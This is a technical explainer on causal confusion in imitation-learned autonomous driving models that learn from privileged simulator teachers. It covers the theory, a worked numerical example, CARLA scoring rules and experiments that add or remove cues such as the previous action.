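# Causal confusion in driving models that learn from a privileged teacher

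## How a driving student learns from a teacher that sees more

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking, or into a short path for the car to follow. Most learn by imitation, which means engineers record a competent driver and train the network to reproduce what the driver did. In simulation, the driver is usually another program that reads the exact state of the simulated road. Researchers call that program the teacher (also the expert or the coach) and the network that copies it the student.

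Causal confusion is one way the copying fails. The student reproduces the teacher's recorded actions accurately by relying on things that accompany those actions instead of the things that cause them, so it drives badly once it controls the car itself.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning applied to driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, set it out as follows. While the teacher drives, a computer stores three things at each moment *i*: the observation *o* (a camera image and the car's speed), a navigation command *c* such as "turn left at the next junction", and the teacher's action *a*. Training then looks for the network parameters θ that make the total error as small as possible:

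$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here π is the student and ℓ measures how far its prediction is from the recorded action. The student needs the command because the same view of a crossroads calls for different steering on different routes. It needs the speed because a single image does not show how fast the car is going, and without that information it cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed.

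The formula does not distinguish an input that made the teacher brake from one that merely tends to be present when the teacher brakes, so the student can learn to rely on any input that lowers the error.

The sum also covers only situations that the teacher got into. A student that drifts half a metre off the lane centre soon faces views that the recordings hardly contain, makes larger errors there, and drifts further. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the student brings about is called distribution shift. A driving model can cause this shift itself because its output affects its next input, whereas an image classifier's answer about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

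### The two-stage recipe

Much of the research on driving students uses CARLA, a free simulator of urban traffic that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). The simulator renders streets, weather, vehicles and pedestrians for virtual cameras. It also provides the exact position and bounding box of every moving object, the state of the traffic lights and the local speed limit. A teacher that uses this data is "privileged" because it has exact information that the student's sensors do not provide.

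Researchers first build a teacher that drives from the exact state. Then they record the student's sensor readings and the teacher's actions at each moment, and train the student to reproduce those actions from the sensor readings alone. The student has no access to the exact state when it is tested. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of the simulator's public competition, allows up to eight cameras, two LiDAR units (laser scanners that measure distance) and four radars, along with satellite positioning, motion sensors and a speedometer. Teams that use the simulator's ground truth face a ban.

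Teachers come from hand-written rules, from imitation or from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). PDM-Lite, the rule-based teacher behind many recent students, shows how much a program can do with exact data. As Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe it, PDM-Lite

1. plans a dense path along the route, and shifts part of the path sideways where an obstacle requires it;
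2. forecasts every other road user two seconds ahead, on the assumption that each keeps its present controls;
3. picks the road user it should follow and computes a target speed with a standard car-following formula;
4. simulates its own motion at that speed and checks whether its bounding box would overlap anyone else's;
5. sets the target speed to zero if it finds an overlap, and otherwise drives on.

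*Coaching a Teachable Student* (Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar, 2023) trains a network as the teacher. The network receives an exact top-down drawing of the road, with no camera images, and learns to imitate a rule-based driver. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) trains its teacher, Roach, on a similar drawing, but uses reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

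Researchers still commonly train driving models this way. The vision-language model in *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) learned from about three million frames of PDM-Lite's driving. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes a camera-based student whose teacher learned through self-play with an exact description of the scene.

Developers use a program as the teacher instead of a person partly to save labor. A program can produce demonstrations day and night, in any weather, with a precise label on every frame. It can also label the right action in frames recorded while another driver controls the car. Recording what a human driver does is easy, but people find it hard to say what the right steering angle would have been in thousands of frames of someone else's mistakes.

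Using a privileged teacher can also make the learning problem easier. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), which gave the method its popular name, argued that direct imitation from images combines two hard tasks, learning to see and learning to act. A privileged teacher can learn to act without also having to learn to see, and the student can then concentrate on learning to see.

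Exact information alone does not make a good driver, though. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports swapping the inputs of PLUTO, a learned planner that normally receives the exact scene, and VAD, a camera-based model. With VAD's camera-derived features in place of exact data, PLUTO's score on a 100-point scale fell only from 64.74 to 61.37. VAD's score rose only from 44.31 to 48.76 with exact data. PDM-Lite, which also reads the exact scene, scored 97 on the same routes when Zimmerlin and colleagues tested it. A good deal of a teacher's value must therefore come from how it uses exact information.

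### What the teacher can pass on

Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs or internal features. The most basic output is the action itself (steering, throttle or brake). Many teachers instead provide a planned path, a series of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds, which a simple controller turns into pedal and wheel movements. The student in *Coaching a Teachable Student*, for instance, predicts ten points covering two and a half seconds.

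A neural network teacher can give the student more to learn from. Roach computes a probability distribution over actions, so a student can learn that gentle braking and coasting were both reasonable while acceleration was not. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the teacher's distribution and the student's. Roach also estimates how well the rest of the drive is likely to go, and this estimate can serve as an extra training target.

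Internal features are the numbers inside the teacher's network that describe the scene in compressed form, and the network computes its action from them. A student can learn to produce the same numbers from camera images, usually by minimising the squared distance between its numbers and the teacher's. This is appealing because the teacher's input contains no information about lighting or weather, so its features do not depend on them.

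The last item is a label for a situation the student reached by its own driving. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a procedure for collecting such labels, and tested it on a car-racing video game. The student drives, the teacher labels each moment with the action it would have taken, and those labels join the training data. The content of a label may be the same as before, but the car is in a different place when the teacher gives it.

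### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which also uses the name "causal misidentification", gives the standard example. Two students with identical networks are trained on the same drives. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver presses the brake. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked.

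Braking lasts for many frames, so in the recordings a lit brake indicator on the dashboard almost always means the teacher is braking. The student that can see the indicator learns to brake when it is lit. This rule fails only in the frame or so where braking begins, so the failure barely affects the student's average error. But when the student is driving and a pedestrian steps out, the indicator is off because nobody has braked yet, so the student does not brake and the indicator stays off. The student with the masked dashboard has to predict braking from something else, so it attends to the pedestrian and stops.

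The brake light is a spurious cue because it correlates with the teacher's action in the training data without causing it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine trace such cues to the order of events. Recent events, including the teacher's previous action, affect both the present observation and the present action, so parts of the observation can correlate closely with the action without influencing it. An intervention can distinguish these cues from causes. If someone switched the brake light on and off by hand, the teacher's braking would not change.

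The dashboard example is hypothetical, but it yields a sign that researchers can look for: a student with more information predicts the teacher's actions better but drives worse. Extra information that improves predictions on fresh data normally helps, but de Haan and colleagues found the reverse in the video game Pong when they printed the player's previous action as a number in a corner of the screen. The student that saw the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than the student that didn't, but scored fewer points when it played. The spurious cue works as long as the teacher is acting, so it still helps on unseen demonstrations. Overfitting cannot explain this result, because an overfitted model predicts unseen demonstrations badly.

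Two special cases recur in driving. The copycat problem arises when the student predicts the teacher's next action from traces of the previous one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, illustrate it with a car that waits at a red light and moves off on green. In a recording of 200 frames with one switch from brake to throttle, a student that always repeats the last action gets 198 of 199 predictions right, and would sit at the light for ever. (Some later writers, including those of *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), stretch the term to cover unintended shortcuts in general.)

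In the inertia problem, the student stops and then fails to start again. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which a stationary car nearly always remains stationary in the next frame, so the student learns to treat low speed as a cue not to accelerate. The error comes from the speed reading, which the student needs in order to drive.

### Testing a student

Open-loop evaluation compares a model's predictions with recorded driving. It is repeatable and takes little computing, but it is close to useless for detecting causal confusion because the recorded car carries on correctly whatever the model predicts. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that it cannot measure recovery from a model's own mistakes and may favour models that rely on the car's own motion. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives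 and its actions affect what happens next. This takes far more computing, the results vary from run to run, and a simulator does not fully reproduce a real street, but it would show that the brake-light student fails to stop for pedestrians.

CARLA has three scores for closed-loop driving. Route Completion is the percentage of the route the car covers. The Infraction Score is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each violation. The Driving Score is the product of the two, with a maximum of 100. A benchmark's overall score is the average over its routes.

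The way violations reduce the factor has changed. Under version 2.0 of the rules each violation multiplied it by a number below 1, which made stopping early a good tactic: a car that halts after 60 per cent of a route with a clean record scores 60, while one that finishes after two violations at a factor of 0.7 each scores 49. In March 2025 the CARLA Leaderboard moved to version 2.1, in which

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

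where *n* counts violations of type *j* and *c* is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light. One collision with a vehicle and one red light on a finished route give 100/2.1, or about 48. The organisers advise against comparing scores across the two versions. Research papers did not all switch. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, still used the older rule nine months later.

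Separate scores for Route Completion and infractions help diagnose the inertia problem. A student with this problem commits few violations while it stands still, so its Infraction Score can be high even though its Route Completion is low. CARLA ends the route after 180 simulated seconds without any action.

Four sets of CARLA routes matter for the evidence on causal confusion:

- Town05 Long consists of long routes through a single town. It appears mostly in older work; *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, lists a 2023 model, DriveMLM, at 4.7 points above the Apollo driving system.
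- Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres in six towns, with dangerous situations along the way. The best student of Nguyen and colleagues reached a Driving Score of 62 in December 2025, against 73 for its teacher.
- Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one dangerous situation. *AgentMoT* (2026) reports 94.48 on one version of the benchmark and 92.33 on the next, the best result among students of PDM-Lite. Nguyen's student, with a different teacher, had reached 95.2 a year earlier.
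- Town13 has 20 routes averaging more than 12 kilometres, in a town that the student has never met in training. Nguyen's student scored 2.65 there in December 2025 and PDM-Lite 36.3, both under the older penalty rule, which is harsh on long routes.

Students drive almost as well as their teachers on short routes in familiar towns, but much worse on long routes in a new town. Causal confusion is one possible reason for the gap, along with perception failures and the difficulty of unfamiliar streets.

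Distillation can increase or reduce causal confusion because it changes what the student copies, from whom, and in which situations. PDM-Lite, a privileged teacher, by default slows for a pedestrian who is about to step out from behind a parked car, even while the car still hides the pedestrian from the camera. The student then gets a braking label with no visible cause, and it can lower its error by relying on anything else in view that tends to accompany braking. But a privileged teacher can also label the moment when a student sits motionless at a green light, and the label "accelerate" helps break the link between low speed and staying still.

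## Theory: why the best copy of a better-informed teacher can rely on the wrong cue

When a privileged teacher reacts to things that the student's sensors miss, the rule that best fits the recordings may rely on a spurious cue. For example, the student may keep braking because it was braking a moment ago. In that case, more recordings or a larger network won't correct the error, because even a perfect learner with unlimited recordings will settle on that rule.

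### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly influences the second. In de Haan and colleagues' graph for imitation, $X^t$ is the observation at moment $t$, split into components such as the distance to a pedestrian, the car's speed and the state of the brake light. $A^t$ is the teacher's action, and $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$ combines the previous observation and action. Arrows run from $Z^t$ to every component of $X^t$, because each moment depends on the one before. Arrows also run from some components of $X^t$ to $A^t$. These components are the causes of the action, and the rest are nuisance variables.

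The causal graph has no arrow from the brake light to the action, but the two are correlated because $Z^t$ influences both. This makes $Z^t$ a confounder.

The graph distinguishes two probabilities. The first, $p(A \mid X)$, is how often the teacher takes action $A$ in recorded frames where the observation is $X$. The second, $p(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, is how often the teacher would take $A$ if someone set the observation to $X$ by hand. Setting $X$ by hand deletes the arrows from $Z$ to $X$, because the past no longer determines $X$, but keeps the arrows from the causes to the teacher's action. Behaviour cloning estimates the first probability. A student that is driving needs the second, because its own actions now affect $Z$ and may break any correlation that depended on the teacher's past actions.

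De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine prove that a learner whose causal model gives the right $p(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ for every observation and action must have the right graph. Intervening on $X$ removes the arrows into it, so a component can then be related to the action only through its own direct arrow. The components that still matter are therefore exactly those with an arrow to the action. The proof assumes "faithfulness", meaning that every statistical independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph rather than a numerical accident. It also assumes that the observation comes in separate components, which a camera image does not, and that these components include everything that causes the teacher's actions.

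The result concerns exact agreement under every possible intervention, which is more than safe driving requires. Having the right causal graph does not guarantee safe driving either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested cloned students that received only the inputs a known causal graph marks as safe and steered simulated walking robots through mazes. A four-legged robot reached 89% of the teacher's success rate in a medium maze and 71% in a large one. A humanoid, which needed over a thousand steps, reached 31%. Small errors accumulated and carried the robots off the demonstrated paths.

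### Why recordings do not settle the graph

Some algorithms infer causal graphs from passive data by testing which quantities are independent once others are known. In de Haan's graph, a component causes the action if it still carries information about the action when $Z$ is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, a toy task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, after adding the previous action to the student's inputs as a nuisance variable. The two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the teacher's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.65. Given $Z$, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance variable's was slightly the highest. The algorithm would therefore find no cause of the action in the observation.

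The test fails because the previous state and action determine the present state exactly in this task, so $X$ adds no information given $Z$. This violates faithfulness. The same problem arises in driving wherever part of the scene is fixed or fully predictable, such as the car's own frame in the image.

An intervention is therefore necessary, but a modest one can help. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) randomise only the starting state of each demonstration. Assuming, among other things, that the teacher's way of reacting does not change over time, they prove that their method never discards a real cause and that randomising the start lets it discard more spurious inputs. They consider only nuisance variables that the student can see, not causes that only the teacher can see.

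Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that causality is the problem. A confounder in the strict sense makes $p(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ differ from $p(A \mid X)$, and they found none in de Haan's experiments, where all the variables are observed. With unlimited recordings that cover every situation and a flexible enough network, cloning recovers the teacher's rule. They argue that the student fails because finite data or too restricted a network leaves a small error, which feedback between the student's actions and its inputs then magnifies.

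They concede, however, that an unobserved confounder would make cloning fail even with infinite data. A privileged teacher introduces such a confounder, so the objection does not apply to its student. The objection is sound in principle for a student with the same inputs as its teacher, although recordings are unlikely to cover "every situation" when a competent driver hardly ever brakes without a reason.

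*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that a student can match how often its teacher takes each action in each recorded situation and still do no better than chance. In its example, drones record the speeds and positions of cars on a highway, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human drivers also watch. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the drivers score 1 every time, while a student that matches their action frequencies exactly scores 0.5.

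The same paper gives a condition under which the causal graph alone guarantees that imitation can succeed. Knowing some set of the student's inputs must remove every connection between the teacher's action and the outcome except the action's own effect. The condition would hold for a hidden tail light that affected the drivers' choices but did not otherwise affect the outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to series of decisions and gives the example of a driver who hears horns that the video does not record. The condition fails when the teacher brakes for a pedestrian the student cannot see, because the pedestrian affects both the braking and whether there is a crash.

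### Averaging over what the student cannot see

The student still learns something in such cases, and Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, work out what. Let $S$ be the full state of the world, $f(S)$ the part that the student observes, and $\mu$ the distribution of states in the training data. Then the student's policy for an observation $o$ is

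$$\pi^{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\pi^{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

The student learns the teacher's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to it, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data. This is the best case, in which the student can represent any rule based on its observations and training finds the optimum.

A student that learns the average of its teacher's good actions can act badly. Weihs and colleagues imagine four doors. One gives 1 point but opens only with a code that the student would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each. The teacher knows which door is best and goes straight to it. Those three doors look identical to the student, so it learns to choose among them at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although it could have gained 1 point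 by finding the code.

The teacher's policy is not the best one for a student that observes less, a problem called the imitation gap. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a well-informed teacher never shows how to gather information. In its version of a classic puzzle, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The teacher knows where the tiger is, so it never stops to listen. A copy of the teacher gets an average reward of −45, while an agent that listens first gets 9, assuming perfect hearing and ignoring the discount on later rewards. In the driving example from *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024), a student learns from drives in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. It should slow down, but no recording shows a car slowing down because of poor visibility.

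Many driving students output a single action rather than a probability for each possible action. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), which concerns systems that choose what to measure next, notes that such a student predicts the teacher's most probable action for each observation. This limits how often the student can match the teacher, whatever its architecture.

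Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, separate this ceiling from ordinary training error. They study vision-language models whose teacher receives an enlarged crop of the picture. Write $T_S$ for the teacher's distribution over answers in situation $S$, $\bar{T}_X$ for its average over situations that look the same to the student, and $p_X$ for the student's own distribution. Then

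$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(T_S \,\|\, p_X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(T_S \,\|\, \bar{T}_X)}_{\text{observation residual}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar{T}_X \,\|\, p_X)}_{\text{fitting error}}$$

Better training shrinks only the fitting error. The residual shrinks only if the student gets another input that helps it tell the situations apart, so Dai and colleagues let their student zoom in on the picture. By the same algebra, any input that helps will shrink the residual, whatever the reason it helps. The teacher's previous action also helps on the recordings because it reflects what the teacher saw a moment ago, so a student that lacks information gains from using it.

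### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The gain disappears when the previous action is the student's own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A teacher who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the teacher's choices, without access to the prize's location, correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the model then chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the informed teacher had made it, and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

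The error sits in one factor of a formula. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the past action and $o$ what followed. The two ways of updating a belief about $\theta$ are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first is right when observing the teacher, because the teacher's action is evidence about $\theta$. A student that acts without knowing $\theta$ needs the second, because it can learn about $\theta$ from the results of its action but not from the action itself.

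Ortega and colleagues tested both formulas on a problem with five slot machines and a teacher that plays the best machine 60% of the time. Each run lasted twenty rounds. In two of the three runs with the first formula, the learner settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs with the second, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment, also with five choices. When cloning failed, the student picked a choice at random and repeated it, so it was right one time in five even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. Whether this happened depended on how noisy the feedback was and how often the teacher erred, and a slight change in either could determine whether the student ever matched its teacher. Cloning worked under a wider range of conditions when the teacher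 made more mistakes, because the recordings then more closely resembled the student's own behaviour.

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, divides hidden influences into those that the teacher can observe and noise that it cannot. A student can recover some of the first kind from its past observations of a drive, but the noise can also make those observations misleading.

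Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to have the teacher label the student's own steps, as in DAgger. DAgger was designed to address distribution shift, and a student that could predict the teacher perfectly would gain little from it. When there is a hidden confounder, however, the labels are necessary because a larger model or data set does not remove the bias. Recorded demonstrations cannot in general replace these labels. Once the student departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the student's action may come from a situation where the hidden fact is different.

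### A worked example

A small invented example illustrates all of this with numbers. A hazard is present in 10% of frames and, when present, persists to the next frame with probability 0.9, so one clear frame in 90 is followed by a hazard. The car's actions do not affect whether a hazard is present. The teacher has perfect information and brakes exactly when there is a hazard. The student's sensors miss the hazard in 30% of the frames that contain one, independently from frame to frame, and never give false alarms. The student also sees the previous action.

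On average, 10,000 recorded frames divide up like this:

| Previous action | Hazard now? | Sensors report it | Sensors report nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Yes | 630 | 270 |
| Braking | No | 0 | 100 |
| Not braking | Yes | 70 | 30 |
| Not braking | No | 0 | 8,900 |

A student that uses only its sensors errs whenever they miss a hazard, which happens in 270 + 30 frames, or 3%. A student that ignores the road and repeats the last action errs less often. It is wrong only when a hazard appears or disappears, which happens in 100 + 70 + 30 frames, or 2%.

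The best rule based on these two inputs is to brake if the sensors report a hazard or the car was braking. When the sensors report nothing and the car was not braking, driving on is right in 8,900 frames and wrong in 30. When they report nothing and the car was braking, the teacher braked in 270 frames and drove on in 100, so braking is right more often. The rule therefore errs in 130 frames, or 1.3%, and more recordings would not change which rule is best.

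When the student drives, it brakes the first time its sensors detect a hazard. In the next frame it brakes again because it was braking in the previous one, so it never releases the brake. Clear stretches last 90 frames on average, and the sensors catch 96% of hazards in at least one frame, so the car rarely gets past its first hazard. Once the brake is stuck on, the student is wrong in every clear frame, and clear frames make up 90% of all frames.

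| Rule | Error on the recordings | Error over a long drive |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if a hazard is seen | 3% | 3% |
| Repeat the last action (starting off the brake) | 2% | 10% |
| Brake if a hazard is seen or I was braking | 1.3% | about 90% |
| Brake if a hazard was seen in this frame or the last | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The do-notation accounts for the third row. In recorded frames where the car was braking and the sensors report nothing, the teacher brakes 73% of the time (270 out of 370). If someone instead pressed the brake at random moments, only 3% of the following frames in which the sensors report nothing would contain a hazard (300 out of 9,300). The teacher would therefore brake in only 3% of them, which is the rate the student needs instead of the 73% it learned.

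Strictly, the sensor report does not cause the teacher's braking either, since the hazard causes both. The report is still safe to use because the link between hazard and sensor is the same whoever drives, while the link between hazard and previous action holds only while the teacher chooses the actions. De Haan's rule of relying only on causes applies when the student's inputs include those causes. Otherwise, the student has to rely on correlates that remain linked to the hazard in the same way when it takes over from the teacher.

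The fourth row shows the best that any student can achieve with these sensors, which requires a memory of one frame. If the sensors detect nothing one frame after a sighting, the hazard is still there with probability 73%. After two such frames the probability is 37%, so the student should release the brake. On the recordings, this sound rule has a higher error rate than the bad one (1.8% against 1.3%), because the teacher's previous action reveals with certainty whether a hazard was present one frame ago. No memory of imperfect sightings can match that, so a longer memory does not remove the incentive to rely on the teacher's previous action.

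In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) call the limit in the fourth row "decodability error". They define it as the average probability that the student's best guess about the hidden state is wrong, given everything it has observed, and here it is the same 1.8%. In their theoretical model, distillation competes well with reinforcement learning when the world develops predictably, but randomness can leave an error that no amount of distillation removes. Hazards that followed a timetable, for example, would be easier for the student to track. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, distillation became less competitive as they injected more noise into the movements. Training the teacher with extra noise could make it a better teacher to copy.

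The bad rule fits the recordings better whenever the sensors miss more than one hazard frame in nine. If the miss rate is $m$, then among the recorded frames where the sensors detect nothing, holding the brake matches the teacher in 900$m$ and releasing it matches in 100. At a miss rate of 10% the best rule uses the sensors alone, and at 12% it never releases the brake. This abrupt change is similar to Swamy's sharp boundaries.

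The threshold and the permanent stop both depend on the student always taking the likelier action. A student trained to output probabilities gains from the cue at any miss rate above zero. With 30% misses, the previous action cuts its observation residual from 0.19 to 0.06 bits per frame. If it sampled its actions from those probabilities, it would brake needlessly for just under three frames on average after a hazard, rather than forever.

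The example also shows why recordings cannot determine the causal graph. Suppose a second teacher has the student's poor sensors and, when it was braking and sees nothing, keeps braking 73% of the time. Its previous action, unlike the first teacher's, is a cause of its current one. With suitable probabilities in the other cases, and if sightings occurred with the same frequencies, its recordings would be identical to the first teacher's.

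### Two repairs

One repair is to limit the teacher to what the student's sensors report and have it brake exactly when they report a hazard. A student that relies on the same reports copies this teacher without error, so using the previous action can no longer improve the copy, and training no longer favors it. However, the teacher now misses the hazard in 30% of the frames that contain one, and the student copies those misses.

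The limited teacher's memory must also match the student's. Suppose the teacher uses the better rule, braking if the sensors report a hazard in the current or previous frame, while the student receives only the current report and the previous action. When the sensors report nothing and the car was braking, this teacher brakes 65% of the time. The student's best copy is therefore again "brake if a hazard is seen or I was braking", so once the car starts braking, it never stops.

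The other repair keeps the privileged teacher but changes the frames it labels. Suppose the stuck student controls the car for 10,000 frames, and we record what the teacher would do in each. The previous action is always braking. The sensors detect nothing in 9,300 frames, of which the teacher labels 9,000 "drive on" and 300 "brake". The margin against braking is therefore 8,700 frames, whereas the original recordings had a margin of 170 per 10,000 in favour of it. Adding stuck frames to the recordings makes "drive on" the more common label once they make up about 1.9% of the combined data. In the averaging formula, this repair changes $\mu$ but not the teacher.

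The student then brakes only when it sees a hazard, and is wrong in 3% of frames both on the original recordings and on the road. The labels do not improve its sensors, which still miss the hazard in 30% of the frames that contain one.

The stuck frames also have to stay in the data. Once the student drives by its sensors, it brakes only after a real sighting, so its previous action becomes a good sign of a hazard again. Labels from this better driving favour holding the brake by 189 frames to 70. If engineers removed the stuck frames, or added far more new ones, the student would return to the old rule. A student that remembers its own sightings does not switch between rules in this way. In frames from its own driving, its past actions carry no information beyond those sightings, so with enough such labels it can learn the rule that is wrong 1.8% of the time.

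### Telling four faults apart

The example contains four faults that are easy to confuse because each makes the student drive worse than its teacher.

Perception error is the 30% of hazard frames that the sensors miss, and neither repair affects it. It can also occur without causal confusion. At a miss rate of 10%, the best student still overlooks hazards but gains nothing from using the previous action.

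The imitation gap appears when some errors are worse than others. When the student uses only the current report and that report is blank, a hazard is present with probability 3%. If hitting something is far worse than arriving late, a driver with such sensors should go more slowly all the time. The privileged teacher never does this, so none of its labels demonstrate it, and labelling frames recorded while the student was driving cannot close the gap. Grislain and colleagues similarly argue that procedures like DAgger can work where the student can succeed without departing from the teacher's behaviour, and that elsewhere the student needs another source of guidance, such as a penalty for collisions.

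Distribution shift can be measured by comparing how often each situation occurs in the recordings and in the student's own driving. Frames in which the car was braking and the road is now clear make up 1% of the recordings and 90% of the stuck student's drive, a ratio of 90. Spencer and colleagues prove that a cloned student's average error on the road is at most its error on the recordings times the largest such ratio. Here that limit is 90 × 1.3%, or 117%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The sensors-only student also meets combinations of hazard and previous action at different rates from those in the recordings, but the shift does it no harm because it ignores the previous action.

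Causal confusion is the student's reliance on the previous action, which we can expose with an intervention. If we change only the recorded previous action from "not braking" to "braking", keeping the road and the sensor report the same, the teacher's choice doesn't change, but the confused student's choice flips in frames where the sensors report nothing.

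## Experiments that give the student a cue or take it away

One way to test for causal confusion is to train the same network twice on the same recordings, once with a suspected cue among its inputs and once without. The sign of confusion, as in Pong, is that the student predicts the recorded actions better with the cue but performs worse.

### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues ran this comparison on Pong and four other tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, recorded its behavior, and trained two students to imitate the recordings. One student also received the teacher's previous action, shown on the screen in the games and given as an extra input number in the other tasks. The control student saw the ordinary screen in the games. In the other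 tasks, it received random noise in place of the extra number, so that both students had the same number of inputs.

Both students predicted unseen demonstrations with almost no error. When they acted for themselves, the control student's score approached the teacher's as the number of demonstrations grew. The student given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, and in some tasks it never did.

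The evidence is unusually easy to interpret because de Haan and colleagues added the cue themselves and knew that the teacher didn't use it. The teacher also had no privileged information, so a student could in principle have copied it perfectly while ignoring the cue. A cue can therefore do harm even when the teacher knows nothing that the student doesn't. Where more demonstrations closed the gap, the result agrees with Spencer and colleagues, who attribute such failures to limited data.

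### Drawing the car's past positions

A driving student usually gets its past actions in a less obvious form, such as a record of where the car has just been. *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) tested such a record in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The teacher was the game's own navigation system, recorded for 2.5 million frames. The students received a camera image and a plan view, a top-down drawing of nearby cars and pedestrians detected in that image. For some students, the plan view also showed the car's own past positions, and for others it showed a rough street map.

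The students then drove in eight places they had not seen in training. If a car was stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver intervened. The prediction error in the table, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity, is the average negative log-probability that the student gave to the teacher's action on unseen recordings.

| Plan view | Added to it | Prediction error | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
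|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Turns with the car | Street map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 | 4.12 |
| North always up | Nothing | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Past positions | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| North always up | Street map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 1.92 | 3.46 |

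De Haan and colleagues reprint the first two rows as evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. When the student could see its past positions, it predicted the teacher better but covered about half the distance between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. Results varied a lot from drive to drive (the 6.49 collisions have a standard deviation of 5.72), but the same pattern appeared with north always up. The absolute numbers are less trustworthy, because Wang and colleagues give no unit for the distances, and if they are in metres they don't match the intervention rates.

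Adding the street map also made driving worse on every measure, but it did not improve prediction. An extra input can evidently do some harm without giving the student a cue that helps it predict, so causal confusion may not account for all the harm from the past positions.

Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the teacher's data. The better prediction of unseen recordings rules that out, as it did in Pong, unless "overfitting" includes learning patterns that hold only while the teacher is driving.

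Engineers at Waymo had already encountered the problem with human teachers. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a student on about 60 days of real driving. Its input was a top-down drawing that included a trail of the car's past positions. They warn that such a student can "cheat" by extending the trail. For example, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail shows that the car is already slowing down, and so never stop when it drives itself.

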